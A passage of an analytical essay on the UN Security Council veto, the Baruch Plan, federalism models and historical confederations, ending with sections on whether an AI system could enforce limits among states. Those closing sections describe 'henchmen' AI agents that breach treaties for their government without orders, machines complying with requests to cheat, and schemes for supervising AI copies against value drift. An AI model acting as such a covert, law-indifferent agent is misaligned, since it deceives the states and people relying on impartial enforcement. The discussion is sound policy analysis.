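NATO's defenders argued that civilians would stay in danger as long as Gaddafi had an army, because his forces were still shelling cities. But the Council had not voted to remove him, and the United States, Britain and France could each veto a resolution to end the mission. The enforcing states had stretched their mandate, which made it harder to get another. Russia and China cited Libya that October when they vetoed a resolution on Syria.

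When Russia invaded Ukraine, it could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. On 25 February 2022, the day after its troops crossed the border, Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding their withdrawal. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2022) lists China, India and the United Arab Emirates as abstaining. The Council then referred the invasion to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply, and on 2 March the Assembly condemned Russia by 141 votes to 5. Western governments imposed their own sanctions and sent Ukraine weapons, relying on the right of collective self-defence in Article 51. They did not send armies to fight Russia, a nuclear power. In February 2025 the Council adopted a short American text calling for an end to the war. The text did not blame Russia, which had vetoed European amendments to it.

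### Who has used the veto

The five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes in public meetings by 7 April 2026, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026):

| Permanent member | On applications to join the UN | On peace and security | Total | Cast since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 27 |
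| Britain | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Two later votes bring Russia's total to at least 158 vetoes and China's to at least 23. A third of the Russian vetoes kept countries out of the UN, mostly in the UN's early years, when the Soviet Union faced a pro-Western majority, so the totals exaggerate the gap between Russia and the United States. The United States cast its first veto in 1970. It began to use the veto often as former colonies joined and the majority changed, most frequently to protect Israel. Britain and France last used their vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama.

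The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. Security Council Report counts 18 vetoed drafts on Syria since 2011. Russia voted against all of them, and China joined it ten times. Seven drafts failed in 2024, the most since 1986.

In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to renew a panel of experts who monitored sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 to 2 in favor, with Somalia and Pakistan abstaining, Lederer (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. The sanctions stayed in force. China's delegate blamed the dispute on the United States, which had left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and twice attacked the country during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

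The following month a veto ended the UN's 35-year mission in Western Sahara. Morocco controls most of this former Spanish colony, and the Polisario Front wants independence for it. The mission had monitored a ceasefire since 1991 and was supposed to prepare a referendum, which never took place. On 30 October the United States proposed a text that favoured autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty and dropped the referendum. It won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed a simple one-year renewal, which got three votes in favour, one against, from the United States, and 11 abstentions (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026). The draft was six votes short of passing, so the United States did not need its veto (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026).

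The mission's mandate ran out the next day. When a mandate expires every year, a veto can end an existing mission as well as prevent change. In *Beyond the Veto*, Gaston warns that the UN may lose its means of monitoring and calming a conflict whose ceasefire broke down in 2020. She argues that the General Assembly could continue some of this work under its own authority.

Counting vetoes also misses the drafts that never reach a vote. Governments often drop a draft once a permanent member threatens to veto it, and Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* notes that this is hard to document.

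### The arguments for and against the veto

The great powers made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. The American, British and Soviet leaders agreed on it at Yalta in February 1945, and smaller states attacked it at the San Francisco conference that spring. Australia tried to remove it from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with many abstentions. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the delegates that if they went home and reported that they had defeated the veto, they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy.

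The great powers' record in the League and the UN supports Connally. The United States never joined the League, Japan and Germany left it in 1933, and Italy left in 1937. No permanent member has left the UN. A power that can veto what it fears most has little reason to leave, and the founders of an AI enforcer might also want a veto.

Defenders also argue that the veto prevents wars. As Claude explained it, a deadlocked Council is better than one whose majority orders action against a great power and starts a world war. Russia still makes this argument. In October 2026 its deputy ambassador to the UN, Anna Evstigneeva, called the veto a guarantee against new global threats and objected to people calling it a defect, according to РАПСИ's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026).

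Claude's reasoning would be stronger if the Council had an army. Since it can only authorise willing states to act, a majority that voted for war against Russia or the United States would still have to find governments prepared to fight it, and hardly any would be. The veto guards against a real danger, but the lack of Article 43 forces already removes most of it.

The veto also covers far more than war between great powers, and permanent members can use it to protect their friends. In June and September 2025 the United States blocked drafts on the Middle East that all 14 other members supported, as SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records. The veto applies even to matters that could not start a world war, such as expert panels, ceasefire monitors and applications for membership. A veto limited to sanctions or force against the permanent member casting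 it would have kept most of the protection Claude wanted and let the Council do more elsewhere, but the great powers of 1945 were unwilling to accept that limit.

Another objection is that the veto belongs to five countries chosen in 1945, when much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. India, which wants a permanent seat, argued in October 2026 that the use of the veto by a few members had undermined the Council's credibility, according to ANI's *India Calls for UNSC Reforms* (2026). But Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment to the Charter, so each can block an amendment that would remove its veto.

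Reformers have therefore tried to make vetoes embarrassing. More than 120 governments, including Britain and France but no other permanent members, have signed a code of conduct promising not to vote against credible action to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. Every permanent member that has cast a veto has spoken at these meetings, although the rule does not require it. Security Council Report credits the meetings with making the Council somewhat more accountable. But vetoes have not become rare, and they blocked seven drafts in 2024.

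Permanent members have also gone to war without asking the Council for approval. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, and its members did not seek a Council vote because they expected Russia to block it. American and Israeli strikes started a war with Iran in February 2026. The Council could take no binding action in either case. This is a clear sign that it is not a common protector in Nozick's sense, since such a protector must be stronger than anyone who might break the peace.

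### Why the great powers have not fought a major war

No great powers have fought each other in a full-scale war since 1945. The nearest exception is Korea, where American and Chinese armies fought for more than two years and Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The Council was supposed to prevent a third world war, and none has happened, but this does not prove that the Council is the reason.

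The strongest case for the UN is that it gave enemies a place to talk and a way to back down. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and vetoed a Council resolution about it. The blockade ended in May 1949, after the American and Soviet delegates, Philip Jessup and Jacob Malik, began talking informally at the UN. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal and vetoed calls to stop. The General Assembly then created a peacekeeping force. American financial pressure made Britain willing to withdraw, and the force let Britain and France hand over their positions to UN troops rather than to Egypt.

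During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American ambassador showed the Council photographs of Soviet missile sites, and the UN's acting secretary-general, U Thant, passed messages between the two sides. But John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev settled the crisis directly. Khrushchev removed the missiles from Cuba, while Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both men feared nuclear war and said so in their letters.

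Such evidence makes nuclear weapons the most convincing single explanation. Great powers had fought terrible wars before, but their leaders could hope to win them. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant, because the great powers had already learned from two world wars how ruinous another would be, and the United States and the Soviet Union were fairly content with what they held in 1945. His argument fits the years before 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. It explains less well why leaders with so many quarrels stayed so careful for decades afterwards, as memories of the war faded. American alliances and growing trade probably helped too.

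The long peace may also owe something to luck. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset compared the years since 1945 with the pattern of wars since 1823. Large wars had always come at irregular times, with long gaps between them, and he calculated that the present peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from chance. Something may have changed since 1945, but 80 years is too short a time to be sure.

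The veto probably played a modest part in keeping the great powers from fighting each other. It kept them talking at the UN and prevented votes that would have put the UN formally at war with one of them, but fear of each other's weapons did more to prevent war.

### The Baruch Plan for an authority without a veto

In 1946 the United States proposed an enforcer that no great power could block. The General Assembly's first resolution had created a UN Atomic Energy Commission that January, five months after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The commission consisted of the Security Council's members and Canada, and its task was to find a way to rid the world of atomic bombs.

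The American proposal began as a report by a small group under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The group rejected the obvious scheme of banning bombs and having inspectors check compliance. The same uranium and plants can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. They would also need as much technical knowledge as the people trying to deceive them.

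Lilienthal's group proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else who mined uranium would then be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own to fall back on.

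President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal. Baruch thought it needed penalties, and on 14 June 1946 he put a tougher version to the commission:

1. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest.
2. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for particular offences. They included possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the authority's plants, and running a dangerous project without its permission.
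3. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
4. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, in stages.

Baruch insisted that he wanted to limit the veto only for atomic weapons. But he gave the authority no army, so punishing a great power would still have required other states to go to war with it. Dean Acheson, the American official who had commissioned Lilienthal's report, therefore thought the penalties would only give the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. If Moscow broke the treaty, the other powers would have to decide whether to fight, whatever the voting rule.

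Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet Union's response five days later. He proposed that all states first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain unchanged. The Americans could not accept this, because they would have given up their bombs with no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building any.

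The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse the American plan:

- Under the stages, it would have opened its territory and given up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more.
- Most of the UN's 51 members at that time were friendly to the United States. Without a veto, Soviet leaders expected a hostile majority to decide who was a violator.
- Foreigners would have owned mines and run plants in a country whose government kept even ordinary economic figures secret.
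- Stalin already had a large bomb project of his own, with help from spies inside the American one.

Historians disagree about whether any offer could have succeeded. Some blame Baruch for demanding terms that he had reason to know Stalin would reject, and the American tests of two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, did not help. Others think Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms. The evidence for this view is stronger, since he had made the Soviet bomb project an urgent priority in August 1945 and never slowed it during the negotiations. But the American plan required the weaker side to take the greater risk first, and a less suspicious government than Stalin's might also have refused.

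On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the main points of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto it. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing the commission's proposals. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

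## What makes limits on a central authority hold

Critics of Baruch's plan objected both that the authority would be too weak to punish a great power and that a hostile majority could use it against one. Similar worries apply to any centre set over self-governing communities. If the centre can't punish communities that shirk their obligations, it runs short of money and troops, as the American Congress did in the 1780s. But a centre strong enough to punish them may also be able to take powers that the rules leave to the communities.

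### The strength dilemma

A central government strong enough to stop its members from shirking their obligations may also be able to encroach on their autonomy. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) argues that easing either problem makes the other worse. Russia has had both problems. In the 1990s, many of its regions withheld taxes from a weak government in Moscow. Vladimir Putin then strengthened the central government, and from 2005 he chose the regional governors.

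In *Federalism* (1964), the American political scientist William Riker described the founding of a federation as a bargain between politicians who want a larger state but cannot conquer one, and provincial politicians who join because they fear an outside enemy or want a share in the larger state's power. Afterwards, the party system does much to preserve the bargain, because national leaders who need provincial party bosses to win elections have good reason to leave the provinces alone. Riker's theory explains the founding of a union better than the later limits on its central government, because enemies can disappear and parties can centralise.

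De Figueiredo and Weingast (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, model what happens after a federal bargain is made. Suppose each community owes the centre one unit a year, and the centre catches a quarter of those that don't pay. The fine must then be more than four units to deter shirking, because a fine of three units has an expected penalty of only 0.75, which is less than the one unit a community saves by not paying.

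The centre now has money and the power to punish, so it needs a reason not to keep everything. It could take all of this year's payments and lose the union, or keep a share every year. If it values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today, keeping a tenth of the payments every year forever is worth as much to it as taking all of this year's payments, so the communities must let it keep at least a tenth.

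Suppose also that each unit the centre spends on common services produces two units of benefit. If the centre keeps more than half of what it collects, the communities get back less than they pay, and they will leave. The arrangement can last if the centre keeps any share between a tenth and a half. The communities want a share close to a tenth, and a constitution can help them get it by defining in advance what counts as taking too much.

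A community will accept worse terms from the centre if it would lose more by leaving. If it would lose two units, for example, it will stay even when the centre keeps 60 per cent. An army that improves common defence can also increase what a community would lose by seceding, so communities that want better protection usually have to accept a weaker bargaining position.

### Why a king might keep his promises

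A king who wants a loan has reason to promise repayment, but once he has the money he has reason to break the promise. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines why English kings often broke such promises before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, and why the government kept them afterwards. Parliament had to hold a ruler to a bargain, as autonomous communities under a central authority must, although England was not a union of such communities.

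In 1604–05 James I borrowed £111,891, nominally for a year, and he still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. He also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to limit the number of buyers, then broke the promise. By 1622 the price had fallen to £220. He and his son Charles I dismissed judges who ruled against them.

A reputation for honesty would have helped these kings borrow. But North and Weingast point out that a ruler who may lose his throne in a war cares little about what lenders will think in ten years. Reputation therefore restrains rulers least in emergencies, when subjects most need protection.

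The settlement after 1688 gave Parliament control over new taxes and changes to loan terms, let it audit spending, and stopped the king from dismissing judges at will. North and Weingast give two reasons why these limits were self-enforcing, meaning that those able to break them expected to lose by doing so. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, Charles I and James II, and could do it again. Parliament also gave William enough tax revenue to fight France, which removed a major motive for seizing property. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697.

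When communities withhold money from a central authority, they may push it to exceed its powers. Parliaments refused Charles I money in the hope of restraining him, and he looked for ways to raise it without them. A centre with a secure but limited income has less reason to break the rules than one that is always short of funds.

North and Weingast's account has weaknesses. Interest rates did not fall immediately after 1688, and a government fighting a major war would have tried to borrow more anyway. Stasavage argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (2002) that giving more bodies a veto makes a government's promises more credible only when partisan interests align in certain ways. A parliament full of people who lend to the state will protect lenders, but one full of landowners who pay the taxes may not. The threat of removal also depended on force. North and Weingast think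 the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army like those of France and Spain.

James II came close to escaping Parliament's control. During the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many boroughs, which let it exclude its Whig opponents. Boroughs with new charters then elected 104 members of Parliament, only one of them a Whig. The king's own supporters gained from this, but between 1686 and 1688 James turned on them as well, and they joined the Whigs to remove him.

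### A game with a centre and two communities

James II might have kept his throne if he had left his supporters alone. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) explains why, using a game in which people can stop a ruler only by resisting together. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) uses a version in which, when the ruler succeeds in encroaching on someone, the victim loses six units, the ruler gains three, and the other three are wasted.

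In this example, two communities, East and West, each start with eight units. A community that resists loses one unit, and resistance works only if both resist. The centre can take from both, or it can take from East and give West one of the three units it gains. Each cell gives East's result, then West's.

| Who resists | Centre takes from both | Centre takes from East and pays West |
|---|---|---|
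| Both | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Only East | 1, 2 | 1, 9 |
| Only West | 2, 1 | 2, 8 |
| Neither | 2, 2 | 2, 9 |

If the centre takes from both East and West, each community wants to resist as long as the other does, because it then ends up with seven units instead of two. They may still fail to resist together, because a community that resists alone ends up with one unit instead of two.

If the centre takes only from East, West does better by yielding, whether or not East resists. West gets nine units instead of seven if East resists, and nine instead of eight if East yields. East can foresee this, so it yields too. The centre gains two units this way, compared with six from taking from both, but it is much less likely to be defeated.

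West's choice is harder if the game repeats every year. Suppose that once either community lets an encroachment pass, neither trusts the other again, and the centre takes from both every year afterwards. Suppose also that West values income in any year at a third of what the same income would be worth a year earlier. If West and East resist together, West gets seven units this year and eight in every later year. The later years together are worth four units today, so West's total is 11. Its total is ten if it takes the payment, and nine if it resists and East gives in.

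West should therefore help East only if it thinks East is more likely than not to resist. A clear written rule can make West confident enough to help. Under a vague rule against "excessive" taxes, East might think a new tax is lawful, or might expect West to think so. If West puts the chance that East will resist at 40 per cent, resisting is worth 9.8 units to West on average, and West takes the payment. If the rule instead forbids any tax that both assemblies have not approved, everyone can see when the centre breaks it. If West's estimate then rises to 90 per cent, resisting is worth 10.8 units, and a centre that expects both to resist will leave East alone.

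The rule makes each community's behaviour easier for the other to predict, without giving either one more soldiers. A date like 1 January 1624 does this much better than a phrase like "sufficiently achieved", the test of subsidiarity in the EU treaty.

Cason and Mui tested the game on students, who played in groups of three for money. When the players changed groups every round and could not communicate, the leaders encroached in 92.5 per cent of the later rounds. The rate was 75.3 per cent when the two subjects could exchange private messages about whether they intended to resist, and 67.4 per cent when groups stayed together for 50 rounds without messages. With both messages and fixed groups, the rate fell below 45 per cent.

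The leaders soon learned to favour one subject and take from the other. Nearly half of their attempts to take from both came in the first ten rounds, and the subjects defeated 69 per cent of those early attempts by resisting together. After that, 95.5 per cent of attempts had a single victim. Leaders also punished favoured subjects who helped the victim, usually by making them the next target. When Cason and Mui hid the subjects' identities from the leader, which prevented this retaliation, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

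The experiment supports the theory's claims about coordination and favouritism, but it did not include a written rule, so it does not directly show that a constitution helps. Students playing for US$25 to US$40 also risked far less than a province facing an army. Still, real rulers have used the same method as the leaders in the experiment. In 1828 the Ottoman government got the Armenian patriarch to list his Catholic rivals before it exiled thousands of them, and in 1803 princes such as the ruler of Baden accepted the lands of bishops and free cities.

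A centre's officials face a similar problem. A tax collector who refuses an illegal order alone will probably lose his job, but if most collectors refuse, the centre cannot carry the order out. Dragu and Polborn argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013) that legal limits can hold when officials expect to face consequences for violations after the ruler loses power. Officials' decisions also depend on what they expect their colleagues to do, and a law can help align these expectations.

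### Several imperfect safeguards

Weingast's communities have one remedy, joint resistance, which is burdensome and suits only serious violations. In *The Robust Federation* (2008), the political scientist Jenna Bednar treats punishment of one government by another as a blunt tool, with the American Confederation as an example. Bednar argues that retaliation is too burdensome to stop minor violations, so a union also needs milder safeguards, such as courts, elections, and ways for members to take part in central decisions.

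Bednar considers every safeguard imperfect and insufficient alone, but thinks together they can make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose a court, an opposition party and a regional assembly would each stop half of all encroachments by the central government. If their failures are independent, only one encroachment in eight gets past all three. But if the central government appoints the judges, controls the party and pays the assembly, all three may fail together.

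Adding safeguards can block more lawful acts. If each of the three blocks one lawful act in ten, together they block about 27 in 100. Bednar notes that the institutions acting as safeguards often exist for other purposes and have interests of their own, so they may react at the wrong point. New York's veto of the federal import duty protected the state from a new central tax, but it also protected the income New York drew from its neighbours' trade.

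Safeguards can also fail together in a crisis. Bednar argues in *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment* that the political process deters encroachment under average conditions but not under extreme ones, when politicians may gamble to stay in office. This resembles North and Weingast's point about kings at war. If a union's safeguards have worked for thirty quiet years, that does not show they would hold in a crisis, when they matter most.

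### The cases side by side

The table treats the four confederations separately because they distributed power so differently. The Holy Roman Empire's dates start with the reforms of 1495.

| Case | Scope | Force and money | Who judged oversteps | Strongest member | Exit | Duration | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman religious communities | Whatever the sultan reserved | Sultan's army; payments from clergy | The sultan | Orthodox patriarchate could bargain but not fight | No legal right | Centuries, with no fixed start | Nationalism, war and genocide |
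| Holy Roman Empire | Peace, courts and common laws | Members' troops; no permanent tax | Imperial courts and the Diet | Prussia escaped punishment | No legal right | 1495–1806 | Great powers divided the small members, then Napoleon won |
| American Confederation | War, diplomacy and borrowing | States' payments and troops | In practice, the states | Virginia had one vote, like Georgia | No legal right | 1781–89 | Members replaced it, mainly for lack of money |
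| Dutch Republic | Defence and diplomacy | Provincial quotas; customs duties | The provinces | Holland paid most and usually led | No legal right | 1579–1795 | Debt and French invasion |
| Swiss Confederation | Defence and shared districts | Cantonal militias | Arbitrators, later the Diet's majority | Bern could not dominate | No agreed right | About 1300–1798, 1815–48 | French invasion, then civil war and federation |
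| German Confederation | Defence and internal order | Members' troops | The Diet | Austria and Prussia led while they agreed | No legal right | 1815–66 | Austria and Prussia fought |
| European Union | Listed powers, widened by treaty | Members' payments and customs duties; no army | Its Court of Justice | Germany follows the common rules but can veto treaty change | Legal, and Britain used it | Since 1951 | Still exists |
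| UN Security Council | Threats to peace, as it defines them | Willing members' troops; assessed dues | The Council itself | Five powers have vetoes | No exit clause | Since 1945 | Still exists |

### Six explanations and their counterexamples

The outside enemy in Riker's theory helps explain why members join and pay. The Dutch provinces united against Spain, and the American states paid much less after the war with Britain ended. But in 1786 the states paid almost nothing toward that year's requisition, even though British troops still held forts on American soil. In 1798 the Swiss cantons gave each other little help against France. The UN has no outside enemy, since nearly every country belongs to it. An outside threat can also make encroachment worse. Emperor Ferdinand II issued his order against Protestant church property during a war, when he had a huge army, and the Ottoman government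 tightened its control over Christians in 1821 because it suspected a Russian plot.

A balance of power among members may also help limits on a central authority hold. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, finds that people are more likely to be able to design a self-enforcing constitution if no party to a dispute has a big advantage in civil conflict. The Swiss cantons and the Holy Roman Empire after 1648 fit this fairly well. The Dutch Republic does not, since it lasted more than two centuries even though Holland was far richer than any other province. The German Confederation does not fit either, because its two leading powers were so evenly matched that both were willing to risk war. A balance of power protects small members only while the large ones would rather block each other than divide the small ones between them.

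The centre's dependence on its members better explains why central authorities stay narrow. Under the Articles of Confederation, the American Congress could hardly encroach on the states because it relied on them for money and troops. Members' control over taxes and armies has likewise limited the EU more than the principle of subsidiarity has. The German Confederation is the clearest counterexample, since its weak Diet could still impose the Carlsbad Decrees on every member when Austria and Prussia agreed. Dependence restrains a centre that needs the support of many members, but two members may be able to use the centre against the rest if it needs only their support.

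Communities that depend on the centre may also be less able to limit it. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026) argues that federalism offers little resistance when regional governments rely on central money, and that these governments may then carry out authoritarian policies for the centre. The EU used its money to defend independent courts in Hungary, but a centre with worse aims could use the same method.

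A court is neither necessary nor sufficient to make limits on a central authority hold. The old Swiss Confederation survived for centuries with arbitrators and no permanent court, while the Holy Roman Empire had two supreme courts and still could not discipline Prussia. A court is more effective when other people are ready to act on its judgments, since a ruling can show them that someone has broken the rules. The court's independence matters too, as the Stuart kings' dismissals of judges show.

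De Figueiredo and Weingast's model predicts that easier exit will restrain the centre, and the EU partly fits this prediction. But the Holy Roman Empire and the Dutch Republic lasted for centuries without a legal right to leave. Easy exit also makes it harder to punish shirking or aggression. Japan, Germany and Italy left the League of Nations in the 1930s, and leaving did not hinder their aggression. A community without territory, such as the Armenians of Istanbul, may have nowhere to go.

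Finally, limits may hold because the members agree to keep divisive matters off the common agenda. The Westphalian rules on religion are the best example, and the Holy Roman Empire had no general religious war after 1648. But the Swiss Confederation survived four civil wars over religion, the last in 1712, so a union can survive even when it fails to control such disputes. Keeping an issue off the agenda can also postpone a conflict without settling it. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery, and the country went to war over slavery in 1861.

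None of the six explanations fits every case. A central authority's dependence on many members best explains why its powers stayed narrow, but it does not explain peace and often makes shirking worse. Small members survived longest where several conditions worked together, as in the Empire after 1648, which had rival great powers, usable courts and fixed religious rules. This supports Bednar's view of safeguards more than any single-cause theory.

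### Limits of the inference

Eight cases are too few to separate the six explanations. Even if each condition is treated as either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and most have no example in the table. The cases also influenced each other, so they provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. Madison studied the Dutch and the Germans before he helped write the US Constitution, the Swiss borrowed from that constitution in 1848, and Austria and Prussia dominated both the late Empire and the German Confederation.

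People also tend to study orders that lasted or that belonged to powerful countries. In June 1960 Senegal and French Sudan, now Mali, became independent as the Mali Federation, which broke up two months later. A fair sample would include many more short-lived unions. Some of them may have had clear charters, balanced members and a right to leave, and failed anyway.

Whether a limit counts as having held also depends on which historians one follows. The Ottoman millets look like a constitutional settlement lasting nearly five centuries in the old textbook account, but like a series of revocable deals on Ueno's evidence. Historians would have counted the Holy Roman Empire as a failure in the nineteenth century and would count it as a partial success today. North and Weingast acknowledge that their account of England centres on the problems that the winners of 1688 wanted to solve, and the losers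 might have described the same settlement as a seizure of power.

How long an arrangement lasts is also different from how well it works. The American Confederation lasted only eight years, but its central authority stayed narrow, and the states governed themselves and fought no wars against each other. Ottoman communal autonomy lasted for centuries but did not save the Armenians. The Security Council has existed for more than 80 years, and its permanent members have started several wars in that time. The cantons of the Swiss Confederation governed themselves, but the people of Thurgau lived under their neighbours' rule for more than 300 years.

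## Causes of past failure that an AI enforcer might remove

Many past central authorities failed because they relied on people. Soldiers needed pay, officials hid bad news, and princes who enforced a judgment sometimes kept the land they seized. An AI enforcer might not have these weaknesses, and if so, some of these failures are poor guides to how it would perform.

### Money, troops and information

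The American Congress and the UN Security Council both had to ask their members for money and soldiers. An AI enforcer could run its own machines and perhaps earn its own income, but its founders would still have to supply the first data centres and weapons. The free-rider problem would therefore arise only at the start instead of every year. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman concedes that countries might refuse to supply even these, in which case the system would have to rely on diplomacy.

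Surveillance could also become much cheaper. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers an extreme case in which an AI system watches every person all the time. In 2022, chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, so watching one person would cost $87,600 a year and watching eight billion would cost about $700 trillion, several times world output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 6-fold fall would reduce the total to about $117 trillion, around world output, and a 300-fold fall would reduce it to $2.3 trillion. A dominant institution would probably need far less surveillance, since it could concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and potential rivals.

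Better information would have helped several of the historical central authorities. Hamilton complained that nobody could prove whether a state that withheld its quota was unable or unwilling to pay, and a system that could read every customs ledger might have shown which was true. But governments often refuse inspection because an inspector looking for one weapon also learns other secrets. Maas and Olasunkanmi note in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025) that this problem has undermined arms control agreements before.

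A commenter on Neyman's proposal suggests letting the inspected country wipe the AI inspector's memory after each visit, so that only a report on the agreed subject leaves the building. No human inspector could offer this safeguard. Another commenter replied that people would still doubt that the searches were only for bioweapons, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other things. Wiping the memory would help only if both sides could confirm what the inspector had sent out before the wipe.

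### Enforcers with interests of their own

Bavaria enforced a judgment against Donauwörth in 1607 and kept the city. An AI system would have no dynasty to enrich by doing the same. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that designers who understood AI well enough could make a system pursue one goal more single-mindedly than people do, since most people also care about things like survival and status. One of Neyman's commenters thinks impartial enforcement might be the proposal's main advantage, but is less hopeful about impartial judging because powerful states have rarely deferred to neutral judges, even when some were available.

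The advantage disappears if the system secretly serves one member. Maas and Olasunkanmi use the word "henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. Such agents might break a treaty without orders whenever they calculated that a breach would help their government. Unlike soldiers, they would have no moral qualms or fear of prosecution, and they would be less likely to leak to the press. Experiments have found that machines comply with requests to cheat more often than human agents do.

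When Bavarian soldiers occupied Donauwörth, everyone in the city knew whom they served. A biased AI enforcer could be worse, because people might be unable to tell whom it was working for.

### Why an AI institution might last

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that AI could remove old causes of political collapse. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. With AGI, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, people could build institutions that faithfully pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible and leave open whether anyone will do it. They discuss four things that have made governments unstable:

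1. Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. If one institution covered the whole world, there would be no foreign powers to intervene.
2. Ageing and death bring in leaders with different aims. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems need not age, and copies could replace any that were lost.
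3. New technology can favour new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This would end once people had invented everything important. It could stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.
4. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. Loyal AI systems in those jobs would do neither, and rebels without such help would face overwhelming force.

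Foreign intervention did the most damage in the historical cases. French armies overran the Dutch Republic and Switzerland, and Napoleon's victories ended the Holy Roman Empire. The evidence that ageing mattered is weaker. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

The list omits members that outgrow the centre, as Austria and Prussia did. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming that one institution already dominates everyone else.

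To last so long, the institution would have to preserve its instructions without mistakes. Computers can do this by keeping several copies and taking the majority value of each digit. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption before the next check. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with five copies about once in 100,000. Better codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Similar methods protect calculations, and the extra work grows only slightly faster than the length of the calculation.

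The method assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it. The institution would therefore also need copies in distant places.

The copies could hold much more than a written constitution, and might include whole AI minds that had discussed the founders' intentions with them at length and could apply those intentions to new cases. The negotiators at Augsburg in 1555 left several disputes unresolved, and later judges had only the text. A preserved mind could have told them what the negotiators thought about Calvinists, but it could not have settled whether bishops who became Protestant should lose their lands, because the two sides had never agreed about that.

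Perfect storage also does not prevent a system's aims from changing as it learns. People's values are mixed up with everything else they know, and the same may be true of AI. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each hard decision, or give several copies the same information in different orders and see whether they agree. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them. If doubts remained, it could refuse to consider a troubling argument, or halt technological progress. An institution that halted progress might well be stable, but it would no longer be leaving communities to run their own affairs.

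Finnveden and his co-authors are confident in their claims about storage and defence but less sure about alignment and drift. A system is aligned, in their sense, if it competently pursues the goals its makers intended and any failures are honest mistakes. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. They think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough for their purpose, because the institution could use AI of roughly human ability, ban anything stronger and take its time over testing.

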